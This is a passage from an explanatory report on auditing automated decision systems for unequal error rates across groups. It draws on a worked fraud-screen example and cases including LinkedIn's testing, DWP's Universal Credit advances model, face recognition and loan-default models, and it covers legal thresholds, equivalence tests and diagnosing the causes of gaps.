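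Repeating the sums on 1,000 bootstrap samples gives confidence intervals. The product team sees only these averages and intervals, and neither team has a member's identity, probabilities and test value together in readable form. But both teams work for LinkedIn, so the protection depends on the company keeping their keys and files apart. Someone could also try to work out individual answers by comparing repeated runs, so LinkedIn falsifies some self-reports and sets minimum group sizes.

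Osoba and colleagues report tests of two live systems. One ranks members, and they found no sign in its top six places that it ranked Black, Hispanic and Native American members too low or too high. The other recommends items to members, and the quality of its rankings did not differ significantly between the six groups. However, every group's score was below 80 per cent of the score for the system's full test data. This is probably because the test left out members outside the United States and in states whose privacy laws prevented testing, so those tested may not represent the people who use the system.

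They also calculated that a hypothetical classifier would have false positive rates of 0.121 per cent for white members and 0.126 per cent for Black members, but gave no confidence intervals. LinkedIn's formula divides the number of false positives by the number of people in the group, including those who have the condition. On the fraud screen, it would give 4.5 per cent in country A and 8 per cent in country B, reducing the ratio between the countries' rates from 2 to 1.8.

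The encryption works well, with results correct to within 0.0003 on artificial data with known answers, but the guesses of group membership are weaker. Members whose name and address give little indication of their group count almost equally towards every group, which pulls measured gaps towards zero, and the confidence intervals ignore errors in the guesses. LinkedIn's test can also miss real gaps, because it counts a gap as significant only if the groups' intervals do not overlap. For two groups measured equally precisely, the gap must be 3.9 standard errors of either rate, whereas a direct test of the difference would require only 2.8. A finding of no significant gap is therefore only weak evidence that there is no gap.

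### The law on collecting sensitive data

Laws against discrimination can make discrimination harder to measure. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2018 that US rules barred companies offering credit cards and car loans from requiring applicants to state their race. The rules allowed companies to ask applicants to volunteer it, provided the companies explained that the answer would not affect the decision and used it only to check compliance.

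In the European Union, data protection law puts special limits on data about ethnic origin, health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other traits. Sex, age and country of residence are not among them, so comparing the fraud screen's two countries needs no special permission. Comparing ethnic groups does need special permission. Birthplace is borderline because it can reveal ethnic origin.

The EU's AI Act originally let only the providers of high-risk systems, meaning the developers of systems in areas such as hiring, use these special categories of data to find and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with a new Article 4a, and has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The permission now extends to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of other AI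 systems and models. All of them must meet these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date measures such as pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
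- Its records explain why it strictly needed the sensitive data.

The payments company could therefore collect its customers' ethnicity to test the fraud screen even if the screen is not high-risk, provided the possible bias is likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to illegal discrimination. Article 4a does not require the company to do this, though providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to look for bias.

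The digital rights group EDRi objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data. The old provision's conditions still apply, and the main change is that many more organisations can use the permission. According to the National Law Review, EU data protection authorities had accepted a wider permission in January 2026, provided its scope was clear and the processing remained strictly necessary.

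Two of the conditions affect how a company plans its tests. The ban on access by other parties appears to rule out giving the raw data to an outside auditor. And a company that deletes the data after correcting a gap will have to collect them again, and justify doing so, to check whether the gap has returned.

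## Deciding how large a gap is acceptable

The 5-point gap in false positives between countries A and B is unlikely to be due to chance, but the company still has to decide whether it is too large. No general law or technical standard in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States specifies an acceptable gap, so organisations borrow a rule from US employment law or set their own limit.

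### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold is the four-fifths rule in hiring. A hiring procedure needs a closer look if any group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 50 per cent of the men who apply and 30 per cent of the women, the ratio is 0.6, and the employer may have to justify the procedure. If it hires 42 per cent of the women instead, the ratio is 0.84 and the procedure passes.

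A panel of 32 professionals advising California's Fair Employment Practice Commission framed the 80 per cent rule in 1971, and US federal agencies adopted it as a first check in their 1978 guidelines on employee selection. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count against an employer if it is both statistically and practically significant. US courts have questioned the 80 per cent figure as arbitrary since the 1980s.

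The rule compares selection rates, so it can't distinguish mistakes from correct decisions. The table shows the results of applying it to the fraud screen and to a perfect screen that flags every fraudulent case and no others.

| | Country A | Country B | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts not flagged, actual screen | 87.5% | 78% | 0.89 |
| Accounts not flagged, perfect screen | 90% | 80% | 0.89 |
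| Accounts flagged, actual screen | 12.5% | 22% | 1.76 |
| Accounts flagged, perfect screen | 10% | 20% | 2.00 |
| Honest accounts flagged, actual screen | 5% | 10% | 2.00 |
| Honest accounts flagged, perfect screen | 0% | 0% | no gap |

In hiring, the rule compares how often each group gets the good outcome, which here means not being flagged. The actual screen passes with a ratio of 0.89, even though it flags honest customers twice as often in country B. If the company compares flag rates instead, the equivalent upper limit is 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. Both screens then exceed the limit, and the perfect one exceeds it by more.

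The choice of outcome matters most when flags are rare. A screen that flagged 1 per cent of accounts in country A could flag 20.8 per cent in country B and still meet the four-fifths rule if the rule were applied to unflagged accounts, because 79.2 ÷ 99 is 0.8. Anyone using the rule should therefore apply it to the harmful outcome, and to errors if they are known. With a false positive rate of 5 per cent in country A, a maximum ratio of 1.25 would allow 6.25 per cent in country B. The 1.25 ratio is easy to explain but has no legal standing as a limit on errors.

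### Statistical significance as a limit

Some testers accept any gap that is not statistically significant. The result then depends on the sample size, so a company could pass by testing fewer people. If country B had only 100 honest customers and the screen wrongly flagged 10 of them, the gap would still be 5 points, but its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from −0.9 to 10.9 points and the screen would pass. If each country had a million honest customers, the screen would fail with a gap of 0.1 points.

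### A tolerance band fixed in advance

A tolerance band avoids this problem because the company decides before the test how large a gap would matter. It then runs an equivalence test, which compares the confidence interval for the gap with the band:

- If the whole interval lies inside the band, the gap is acceptably small.
- If the whole interval lies outside the band, the gap is too large.
- If the interval crosses an edge of the band, the result is inconclusive.

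The interval for the false positive gap runs from 2.9 to 7.1 points. With a band of ±2 points, the screen fails. With a band of ±5 points, the result is inconclusive, because the true gap could plausibly be 3 points or 7.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the company, which passes only if the data rule out a gap that matters, so a small sample no longer helps it pass. If the true gap were exactly at the edge of the band, a company tested with a 95 per cent interval would pass by mistake no more than about 2.5 per cent of the time.

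A narrower band requires a larger sample. Suppose the true false positive rate were 5 per cent in both countries. With 800 honest customers in country B, the company would have at least an 80 per cent chance of passing only if the band were ±2.6 points or wider. For the same chance, a band of ±2 points would require about 1,450 honest customers there, and a band of ±1 point about 11,000.

### The test of a prior-authorization system

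Many US health insurers pay for a treatment only if they have approved it beforehand, a process called prior authorization. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) used an equivalence test on software made by their company. The software compares a patient's records with the insurer's guideline, then either recommends approval or sends the case to a person, but never recommends refusal.

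The researchers compared the software's recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases and counted every disagreement as an error. They decided against comparing approval rates, because medical guidelines can properly lead to different rates for, say, men and women. Their band for an acceptable gap was ±5 percentage points, which they describe as the smallest difference that matters in this work.

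| Groups compared | Cases | Error rates | 95% interval for the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 6,505 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 |
| Ages 22–50 and 51 or over | 6,786 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 |
| Lower and higher income, judged by type of insurance | 1,929 | 5.9% and 5.7% | −2.6 to 2.8 |
| Non-white and white patients | 920 | 6.7% and 7.3% | −4.8 to 3.7 |

All four intervals fit inside the band, but Selvaraj and colleagues treat the result for race as inconclusive because the sample gave them only a 51 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point gap, below the 80 per cent they had required. They also repeated the comparison with statistical adjustments for the guideline that applied and for one other trait, such as age. The adjusted intervals for sex, age and income stayed inside the band, but all three for race extended outside it, the widest running from −5.0 to 5.7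 points.

Caution about the race result is justified. With an interval as wide as the unadjusted one for race, software with no racial gap would pass only about 27 per cent of the time, so the test could do little to show whether the gap is acceptable. Race was recorded in only 13 per cent of cases, and those patients may not resemble the rest. Combining all non-white patients could also hide a gap that affects one group among them.

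The other three results are more convincing, but the band is generous. When the usual error rate is about 6 per cent, a group with a rate of almost 11 per cent would still fall within a 5-point band. The study also combines two errors that harm different people. An unnecessary referral to a human reviewer delays a patient's treatment, while a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money. If one group had more unnecessary referrals and fewer wrong approvals, its total could look normal while its patients waited longer. Each kind of error needs its own band that takes account of that error's usual rate.

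Adjusting for guidelines shows whether the software treats patients differently when the same guideline applies to them. But if one group more often needs treatments that the software handles badly, its members suffer more errors, and the adjustment removes that difference from the result. Both the adjusted and unadjusted figures are therefore worth reporting.

### Expected harm

A band has to come from somewhere, and the best starting point is the harm that the errors do:

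extra harm = number of people exposed × error-rate gap × average harm per error

Country B has 40 more wrongly frozen accounts (800 × 5 per cent) than it would at country A's false positive rate. It also has 20 more successful frauds (200 × 10 per cent) than it would at country A's rate of missed frauds. Suppose a wrongful freeze costs a customer €100 on average in fees and missed payments, and a missed fraud costs its victim €400. The extra harm is then €4,000 from the freezes and €8,000 from the missed frauds. On these figures, the company should worry more about the missed frauds, though some of the victims may live in other countries.

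The same reasoning can produce a band. If a mistake costs an honest customer €100, and the company decides that honest customers in country B should lose at most €2 more on average than those in country A, the largest acceptable gap is 2 ÷ 100, or 2 percentage points. The company can also meet this standard by making mistakes less harmful instead of rarer. If it cut the cost of a mistake to €20 by unfreezing accounts within an hour, a gap of 10 percentage points would be acceptable.

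The table compares the three methods when the false positive rate is 5 per cent among country A's 9,000 honest customers. The middle row shows country B, and the other two rows are variations on it.

| Honest customers in the other country | False positive rate there | 95% interval for the gap, in points | Significance test | Band of ±2 points | Extra wrongful freezes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | −0.9 to 10.9 | Pass | Inconclusive | 5 |
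| 800 | 10% | 2.9 to 7.1 | Fail | Fail | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.5% | 0.05 to 0.95 | Fail | Pass | 5,000 |

In the last row, the gap makes little difference to any one customer, but it adds 5,000 wrongful freezes, which may well be worth preventing. A limit on total harm, however, can allow almost any treatment of a small group. If the screen wrongly flagged 20 per cent of 20 honest customers in a new country, the gap would add only three freezes. It therefore makes sense to judge fairness by harm per person and to use the total to decide which problem to fix first.

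The severity figures are the weakest part of the calculation. A company can estimate the cost of a late rent payment, but the harm of a wrongful arrest is much harder to express in money. The people affected by the errors may also consider them more serious than the company does, so the company should consult them before setting the band.

### The National Physical Laboratory's criteria

The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested police face search software for the Home Office. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) sets out three alternative criteria, any one of which is enough for a system to count as equitable:

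- Performance does not vary between groups.
- Performance varies, but not by a statistically significant amount.
- Performance varies, but the difference is inconsequential for the people affected when the system is in use.

Equal performance is an unreliable criterion because testers observe error rates only in a sample, and a group with no errors in a small test may still have some in use. Performance can also be equal for one kind of error and unequal for another. At the strictest threshold NPL analysed, the software made no false matches in any group but missed more correct matches for Black people than for white or Asian people.

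The criterion based on significance is hard to defend as a sufficient condition, because almost any system will pass if the test is small enough. NPL tested with 401 volunteers, and at one threshold it judged the variation in false matches too small to assess as significant. The system would pass under this criterion at that threshold.

Differences should be judged by whether they are inconsequential, and NPL's own glossary defines "equitable" only in those terms. But NPL sets no limit for what counts as inconsequential. Whether a difference is inconsequential also depends on the match threshold and on whose faces are in the database, so the answer can change when the police change either. The criteria would work better if NPL set a numerical limit and replaced the significance test with an equivalence test against that limit.

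### The Universal Credit advances model

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who can't wait for their first payment can request an advance, which they later repay. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to score these requests for fraud risk, and staff review the ones it refers. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, published in July 2025, assesses the model's fairness over the year to March 2025.

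DWP compared groups on how often the model referred their requests and on precision, the share of those referrals that were correct, meaning that staff then refused the advance. DWP borrowed the four-fifths rule and called any ratio outside 0.80 to 1.25 "notable".

| Group | Compared with | Ratio of referral rates | Ratio of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
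| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 or over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The result for people aged 66 or over is based on only 0.1 per cent of the data, because few people of that age can claim. Every other ratio is statistically significant except the one for precision among non-UK nationals, which was about the same as among UK nationals.

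The nationality figures resemble those for the fraud screen, which flags more accounts in country B with the same precision. DWP did not publish false positive rates, but its ratios imply a minimum gap. If the model refers requests from one group 2.27 times as often as those from another, and is no more likely to be right when it does, it makes at least 2.27 times as many wrong referrals per 1,000 requests from that group.

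DWP's standard was that the two ratios should be consistent, so if the model refers a group more often, its referrals of that group should also be correct more often. The two youngest groups met this standard. Non-UK nationals and people aged 45 or over did not, and DWP accepted that the model was working less well than expected for some groups.

This standard has a weakness because it compares only the direction of the two ratios. DWP counted the figures for couples as a good result because both ratios were below 1. But a referral of a couple was only a quarter as likely to be correct as a referral of a single claimant, which suggests that the model should have referred far fewer couples than it did. Precision also depends on staff making the right decision, since an honest claimant whom they wrongly refuse counts as a correct referral.

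DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination and that it was reasonable and proportionate to keep using the model. It gave these reasons:

- A member of staff decides every referred case, without seeing the risk score or knowing that the model made the referral.
- A claimant whom staff refuse can apply again, and the refusal does not decide the main Universal Credit claim.
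- Among referred requests that staff approved, the median delay was one day.
- The model finds fraud about three times as efficiently as random checks, and checking everyone would burden all claimants.

It also promised to retrain the model to reduce the gaps by age and nationality.

This is essentially an argument from expected harm, and it has some force, because a one-day delay is a small harm compared with losing the money. But a median doesn't show how long the longest waits were, and people who request an advance may have little to live on while they wait. Besides facing delays, the over-referred groups were more likely to have to find and provide extra evidence, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

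Critics doubt that the benefits justify even modest harm. In a letter to MPs, DWP's most senior official put the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, said this raised questions about whether the model was proportionate (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). DWP would not tell Trendall's publication whether the savings exceeded the cost of building and running the model.

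On these figures, replacing the model with random checks would reduce direct savings by at most about £1.1 million a year if random checks found a third as much fraud as the same number of referrals by the model. This is a rough estimate that ignores any deterrent effect. The burden of checks would then fall evenly, as it did after the Dutch government replaced DUO's risk profiles with a random sample. DWP considered both checking everyone and doing nothing, but did not weigh up random checks in its assessment.

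Critics also object to what DWP left untested. DWP could not compare the people the model referred by race, sex or most other legally protected traits, because too few of them had answered DWP's optional equality questions. Trendall reports that Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch calls on the government to stop using any tool with unexplained bias.

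That demand would be hard to apply literally, because almost any model shows some unexplained difference if the sample is large enough. DWP's limit has the opposite problem, because exceeding it has no agreed consequence. The 2025 assessment defined a notable disparity but not one that would make DWP suspend the model. An internal analysis in February 2024 had already found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, and DWP decided then that they raised no "immediate concerns", according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

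A separate watchdog, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in the UK, was satisfied and closed its inquiry in August 2026. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says DWP showed it confidential information that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. This is weak evidence that there is no gap. A model that does not use nationality can still refer foreign claimants more often than UK nationals if it uses other facts that correlate with nationality, and DWP's own figures show that this model did refer them more often.

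Trendall expected an "effectiveness assessment" to include details of the retraining. DWP sent that assessment to MPs with its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July. In October, an MP asked for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic for all the department's models. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no rates and said that DWP does not use such models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. DWP is now testing another model to choose which existing Universal Credit claims to review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

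### What the law requires

In the United Kingdom, a practice that applies to everyone can still be unlawful under the Equality Act 2010 if it puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The organisation must then show that the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The Act sets no numerical threshold for either the disadvantage or the justification. Section 9 includes nationality in the protected characteristic of race, so DWP could have to justify the 2.27 ratio in court, even though it wrote that nationality is not a protected characteristic.

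**European Union.** The AI Act puts most of its duties on the developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. They must examine their data for bias and take steps to prevent and reduce it. The system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its instructions must state that level and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. Developers must also test the system against measures and thresholds set beforehand, but the Act lets them choose the numbers.

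These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as those above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, they probably won't cover the payments company's screen, because the Act's entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The delay does not affect existing EU laws on discrimination and data protection.

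In the United States, a policy has a disparate impact if it applies the same rules to everyone but disadvantages a protected group. In an employment case, the worker must first show a substantial disparity, and the employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the worker can win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer's purpose with less discriminatory effect. Whether a gap is lawful may therefore depend on how easily the company could have narrowed it.

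On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules and to remove them from federal regulations (Executive Order 14281). That December, the Justice Department removed them from its regulations on federally funded programmes. An executive order can't repeal a statute or overturn a court ruling, so workers and tenants can still bring disparate-impact cases themselves under federal employment and housing law.

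Some states and cities have added rules on automated hiring. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers to have an independent auditor test their automated hiring tools every year, and to publish each group's selection rate as a ratio of the highest group's. The ratio is calculated as in the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no 0.8 threshold and does not cover error rates. Under California regulations in force since 1 October 2025, the state's employment discrimination law applies to automated decisions, and whether an employer tested for bias is relevant evidence. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups, intended or not.

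## Finding the cause of a gap

Once the company decides that a gap is too large, it has to find the cause, because a remedy for one cause may not fix another. If the screen wrongly flags many honest customers in country B because it learned from too few accounts there, more data should help. But if investigators have been recording honest accounts in country B as fraud, more data labeled the same way will contain the same errors.

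### Missed matches and false matches

In face recognition, missed matches and false matches tend to have different causes. According to NIST, missed matches depend strongly on the quality of the photograph. Poor lighting can under-expose dark skin or over-expose fair skin, and a camera that isn't adjusted for very tall or short people photographs their faces at an angle. False matches occur even with excellent photographs. They become more common in one group when the software gives pairs of strangers from that group higher similarity scores, which can happen if the training data include too few of its members.

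The pattern of missed matches changes with the type of photograph. In police mugshots, which follow a standard set-up, Grother and colleagues found the fewest missed matches among Black people and more among Asian and American Indian people. In the hurried border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the most. This points to the photographs as the cause, though the time between a person's two pictures may also have differed between groups.

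A more direct test compares groups using photographs of similar quality. Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025), in *Lights, Camera, Matching*, studied mugshots of white and African American women. Two photographs of the same woman tended to get a lower similarity score if she was white, and many of the white women's photographs were over-exposed. When the researchers selected pairs of almost equal brightness, the gap between the groups' scores shrank by up to 47 per cent. Selecting pairs by how brightness varied across the face reduced it by up to 58 per cent. Scores improved for both groups.

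The evidence on false matches is less direct. Some algorithms developed in China made few false matches among East Asian faces, unlike most of the others in the 2019 study, but the study did not analyse causes, and in NIST's press release Grother called training data only a possible explanation. In *Frequency Matters*, Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025) trained one model on equal numbers of African, Asian, Indian and white faces and another without the African faces. Accuracy on African faces was 92.9 per cent for the first model and 80.3 per cent for the second. The second model was also trained on a quarter fewer photographs in total, which could account for part of the drop. Accuracy combines missed and false matches, so the experiment doesn't show which type of error increased.

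For missed matches, Grother and colleagues suggest research into better cameras and checks on image quality. For false matches, they suggest more diverse training data, a higher threshold or combining face and iris recognition. An airport that bought better cameras would probably still have its gap in false matches, and one that raised its threshold would miss more genuine travellers. Gaps in false matches remain common. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026), the highest false match rate for any group was 2.8 to 3.6 times the lowest in seven openly available systems.

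### Too few training examples

Training usually minimises the average error over all examples, so a group's influence on the model is proportional to its share of the data, as *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) explains. To test whether a group has too few examples, the company can train the screen several times, adding more accounts from country B each time, and measure the errors on the same test accounts. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, fit a curve to the results:

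error rate = floor + *a* ÷ (number of training examples)^*b*

Suppose the company trains the screen three times, with 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 accounts from country B, and each time sets the threshold to catch 70 per cent of frauds in that country. The false positive rates are 15, 12 and 10 per cent. These figures fit a curve with *b* = 0.5 and a floor of 5 per cent, so 16,000 accounts should bring the rate down to 7.5 per cent. If the rate had stayed at 10 per cent throughout, more accounts of the same kind would be unlikely to help.

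Chen, Johansson and Sontag varied the amount of training data for a model that predicts from US census records whether someone has a high income. Increasing the data from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40 per cent. The fitted curves suggested that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data, though such limits are hard to estimate.

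A group that makes up a small share of the training data does not necessarily need a larger one. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied groups' shares from 0 to 100 per cent while keeping the total amount of data fixed. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not it had trained on any, while a skin-lesion model was almost 10 per cent less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none of them. Neither a group's earlier under-representation nor its initial error rate reliably predicted whether it would benefit from a larger share. The difference between the model's internal representations of the two groups before the final training was a better predictor.

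Adding data from elsewhere can even reduce a group's accuracy. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained models on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another. At one hospital, adding data from any other source improved accuracy for white and Black patients but nearly always reduced it for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other". Each test used only 400 patients, so some of the changes in small groups may be due to chance. Even so, the company should plot its curve using data from the source it would actually use.

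### Less informative features

If the curve flattens while country B's error rate is still high, the model may be too simple to fit both countries. The company can check this by training a more flexible model. If that doesn't help either, the recorded features probably contain less information about customers in country B, perhaps because their credit records are shorter. Chen, Johansson and Sontag prove that no model can be expected to close a gap with this cause unless it gets new information or makes worse predictions than it could. This cause is hard to confirm because researchers usually don't have the best possible model to compare with, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes.

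The company can decide what new information to collect by finding the kinds of customer for whom the gap is widest. In the income study, the model missed 41 per cent of high-earning women in managerial jobs but only 16 per cent of the men. In other occupations, it missed 54 per cent of high-earning women and 46 per cent of the men. More detailed categories of managerial job might therefore narrow the gap. A trial on a small sample would show whether a new feature is worth collecting for everyone.

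### Gaps in the best possible model

Pfohl and colleagues used the ideal model to show that a gap can remain even when a model is the best possible for every group, and that more data will not remove such a gap. The simpler fraud model, which scored every account at either 5 or 55 per cent, had this kind of gap.

The simpler model has a gap because honest accounts in country B more often resemble fraudulent ones. Different base rates alone do not produce this gap. If fraudulent accounts looked the same in both countries, and honest accounts did too, any model that ignored the country would have equal error rates in both, however common fraud was in each.

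Pfohl and colleagues recommend that analysts start by stating their causal assumptions, such as whether the features cause the outcome, as when debts may lead to a default, or the outcome causes the features, as when a disease produces symptoms. Analysts should also say whether the groups differ in their features, in how often the outcome occurs, or in how the features relate to the outcome, because this determines which comparison is meaningful.

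The next check for the fraud screen is whether fraud is equally common in the two countries among accounts with the same features, which is a test of conditional independence. One way to test this is to train the model with and without the customer's country. If adding the country improves the predictions, the other features miss some relevant difference between the countries. In US census data, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions of who had public health insurance for nearly every group, but had less effect on predictions of income.

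The last check reweights one population to resemble another. In the simpler fraud model, 10 per cent of accounts in country A and 30 per cent of accounts in country B have a score of 55 per cent. To match country B's mix of scores, the company can count each high-scoring account in country A three times (30 ÷ 10) and each low-scoring one 0.78 times (70 ÷ 90).

| | Honest accounts scoring 5% | Honest accounts scoring 55% (flagged) | False positive rate |
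|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 8,550 | 450 | 5% |
| Country A, reweighted | 6,650 | 1,350 | 16.9% |
| Country B | 665 | 135 | 16.9% |

The different mix of scores accounts for the whole gap, but the result is different for the company's actual screen. Reweighting country A to have country B's share of flagged accounts gives a false positive rate of 9.4 per cent and a false negative rate of 11 per cent. The real rates in country B are 10 and 30 per cent, so the mix of flagged and unflagged accounts cannot explain most of the missed fraud there.

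Pfohl and colleagues warn that a badly fitted model can also pass this check, so the near-match in false positive rates is weak evidence that the model is good. The company should first test whether more data or a better model would reduce the errors.

### Selection bias

The way an organisation selects its records can create or hide a gap. Suppose country B has 1,600 honest customers, but the test data leave out 800 with dormant accounts, which the screen never flags. The screen wrongly flags 80 of the other 800, so the measured false positive rate is 10 per cent. The true rate is 80 ÷ 1,600, or 5 per cent, the same as in country A.

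The data can also hide a real gap. If country B has 800 honest customers, and 40 of the 80 wrongly flagged ones close their accounts and have their records deleted, the measured rate falls from 10 per cent to 40 ÷ 760, or 5.3 per cent. Most of the gap disappears from the data, even though 10 per cent of honest customers were wrongly flagged.

Reweighting and independence tests cannot reliably detect this kind of distortion from the remaining records alone, so the company has to know how accounts entered and left the data. Selective labels are a common source of selection bias.

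### Income and missed loan defaults

Removing features one at a time can help show where a gap comes from. In *Beyond Aggregate Calibration*, Boddupalli (2026) trained models to predict default on 1.34 million loans from the US lender LendingClub. The table shows the share of defaulters each model caught in three income groups: under $50,000, $50,000 to $100,000, and over $100,000.

| Features used | Low income | Middle income | High income | Low minus high |
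|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72.84% | 66.69% | 55.98% | 16.86 points |
| All except income | 68.84% | 67.50% | 61.35% | 7.49 points |
| All except income and interest rate | 62.78% | 63.70% | 59.23% | 3.55 points |

Removing income more than halved the gap. Much of the rest came from the interest rate the lender set at the start of the loan. High-income borrowers who later defaulted had a median rate of 14.49 per cent, against 15.31 per cent for low-income defaulters. The model predicted lower risk for loans with lower rates, so it in effect reproduced the lender's earlier judgement. On loans held back for a final test, the remaining gap was 2.56 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.31 to 3.80.

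Boddupalli attributes the remaining differences mainly to loan amount, which is correlated with income. Middle-income defaulters took out larger loans than low-income defaulters, and the last model rated larger loans as riskier, so it caught slightly more middle-income defaulters. Loan amount does not explain why the model caught high-income defaulters at a lower rate, since it was most likely to miss them at nearly every loan size.

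The study is more useful for finding the cause of the gap than for fixing it, because removing the interest rate narrowed the gap but made the model miss more defaulters in all three income groups. The original gap could also have arisen without any fault in the model. The model's scores were about equally well calibrated across the groups, and if high earners default less often, even the best possible model would tend to miss more of their defaults at a shared threshold.

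### Labels distorted by past decisions

A model can have equal error rates on its recorded labels and still treat groups unequally if those labels are wrong. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues studied the best-known case, an algorithm that selected US patients for extra care using future healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. As *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes, the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients.

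Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, according to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the finding concerns one algorithm at one medical centre.

The company can test for distorted labels by comparing its labels with a better measure of the outcome. It might ask experienced investigators to re-examine 100 recorded frauds from each country without seeing the earlier decisions. If they overturned 5 in country A and 25 in country B, the labels would be a likely cause of the gap. They should also re-examine some accounts recorded as honest, since missed frauds distort the labels.

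Software that looks for suspicious labels is cheaper but less reliable. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) found that these audits become less sensitive when the model has learned the labelling errors. Automatic cleaning can also discard correct labels more often in one group than another. Boddupalli tried a common rule that treats a recorded default as a mistake if the model gave it a very low probability. The rule would have discarded 2.40 per cent of high-income defaults and 0.38 per cent of low-income ones.

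### Conditions that changed after training

If a gap was small at launch and has grown since, either the mix of customers has changed or the same features now mean something different. Reweighting the launch data can separate the two. Suppose 20 per cent of country B's honest accounts were new at launch. The screen wrongly flagged 18 per cent of these and 3 per cent of the older accounts, or 6 per cent overall. New accounts now make up 40 per cent of honest accounts. This change alone would raise the rate to 9 per cent (0.4 × 18 + 0.6 × 3).

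If the rate is actually 10 per cent, the change in customers accounts for three of the four extra points. The remaining point suggests that honest customers have changed in some other way, perhaps by adopting a payment method that the screen associates with fraud. The company should then retrain the screen on recent data.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Several causes can contribute to the same gap, so the company should run more than one test before choosing a remedy.

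| Cause | Sign in the data | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few training examples | The group's error rate keeps falling as its training data grow | Collect more data from the same population |
| Less informative features | The error rate levels off at a high value, and more flexible models do no better | Collect new features that distinguish people within the group |
| Poor capture of the input | The gap shrinks when inputs are of equal quality | Improve cameras, forms or sensors, and reject poor inputs |
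| Different base rates and circumstances | Scores are calibrated in each group, and reweighting removes the gap | Decide whether the harm justifies different thresholds or a change in how the organisation uses the scores |
| Distorted labels | Blind re-examination overturns more labels in one group, or a better measure of the outcome gives different results | Correct the labels or predict a different outcome |
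| Changed conditions | The gap is larger in recent data than at launch | Retrain on recent data |
| Selection bias in the test data | The records leave out different kinds of people in each group | Test on a representative sample before changing the model |

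## Narrowing a gap by changing the data or the training

No threshold in country B can match country A on both error rates. To improve both, the company has to change the fraud screen's training data or training method.

### Deleting the group column

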